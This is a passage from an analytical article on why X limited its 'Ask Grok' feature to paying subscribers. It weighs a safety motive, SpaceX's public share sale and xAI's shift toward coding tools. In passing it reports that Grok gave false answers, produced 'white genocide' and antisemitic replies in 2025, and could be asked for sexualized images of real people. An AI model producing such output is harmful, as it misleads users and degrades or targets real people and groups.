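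A subscription rule is badly designed for preventing false statements. It might deter someone from requesting a sexualized image of a real person, because they know what they are asking for and X has their payment details. But many of Grok's false statements came in answer to ordinary questions, so knowing who asked would not prevent them. Subscribers could also still prompt the same errors.

The feature's history also counts against a safety motive. xAI did not limit Ask Grok to subscribers after Grok's "white genocide" and antisemitic replies in 2025. If X later restricted free users only at busy times, they could again prompt public answers when demand was low. X would have had little reason to base the rule on demand if it was worried about what Grok might write.

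### SpaceX's share sale and the shift toward coding

Landymore also connects the limit with SpaceX's plan to sell shares to the public, suggesting that Musk was "cleaning up xAI's act" beforehand. SpaceX was aiming for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in what would be the largest such sale in history. Landymore cites events from around the time of the limit. Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and promised to rebuild it. All but three of its cofounders had left, and the Financial Times reported that Musk had ordered another round of layoffs.

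More subscribers would have helped SpaceX tell investors that it could earn more from X's users, and the dates fit this explanation reasonably well. SpaceX's investor document covers results up to 31 March, so it includes the first 20 days of the limit. The company went public on 12 June and had expected to sell about 556 million shares at $135 each, for a total of roughly $75 billion.

However, a free feature could also help sell the shares. SpaceX told investors how many people used Grok and presented its close connection with X as an advantage over competitors. If SpaceX counted tagging Grok as using it, the limit risked lowering the user count it gave investors. The savings would have made no visible difference to the AI segment's results. At 5 cents per answer, 20 days without free answers saved about $260,000, while the segment lost $2.469 billion on its operations that quarter.

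Landymore also suggests that X restricted Ask Grok because Musk had renewed his focus on software development. Musk had just admitted at a conference that "Grok is currently behind in coding", and his frustration with xAI's coding assistant reportedly led to the layoffs. Landymore argues that coding tools are one of the few dependable ways to make money from generative AI, because large companies will pay for them.

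Later events confirm that coding was a priority. By June, SpaceX was working with Cursor to improve Grok and possibly to build jointly owned coding models, and by October it had bought Cursor. But xAI could pursue coding without closing Ask Grok to free users. Landymore prefaces the suggested link with "Perhaps" and cites no one at the company who connected the two decisions. Ending free answers also freed little computing power for coding projects. A focus on coding could have made managers less willing to keep paying for a free feature, but there is no direct evidence that it did.
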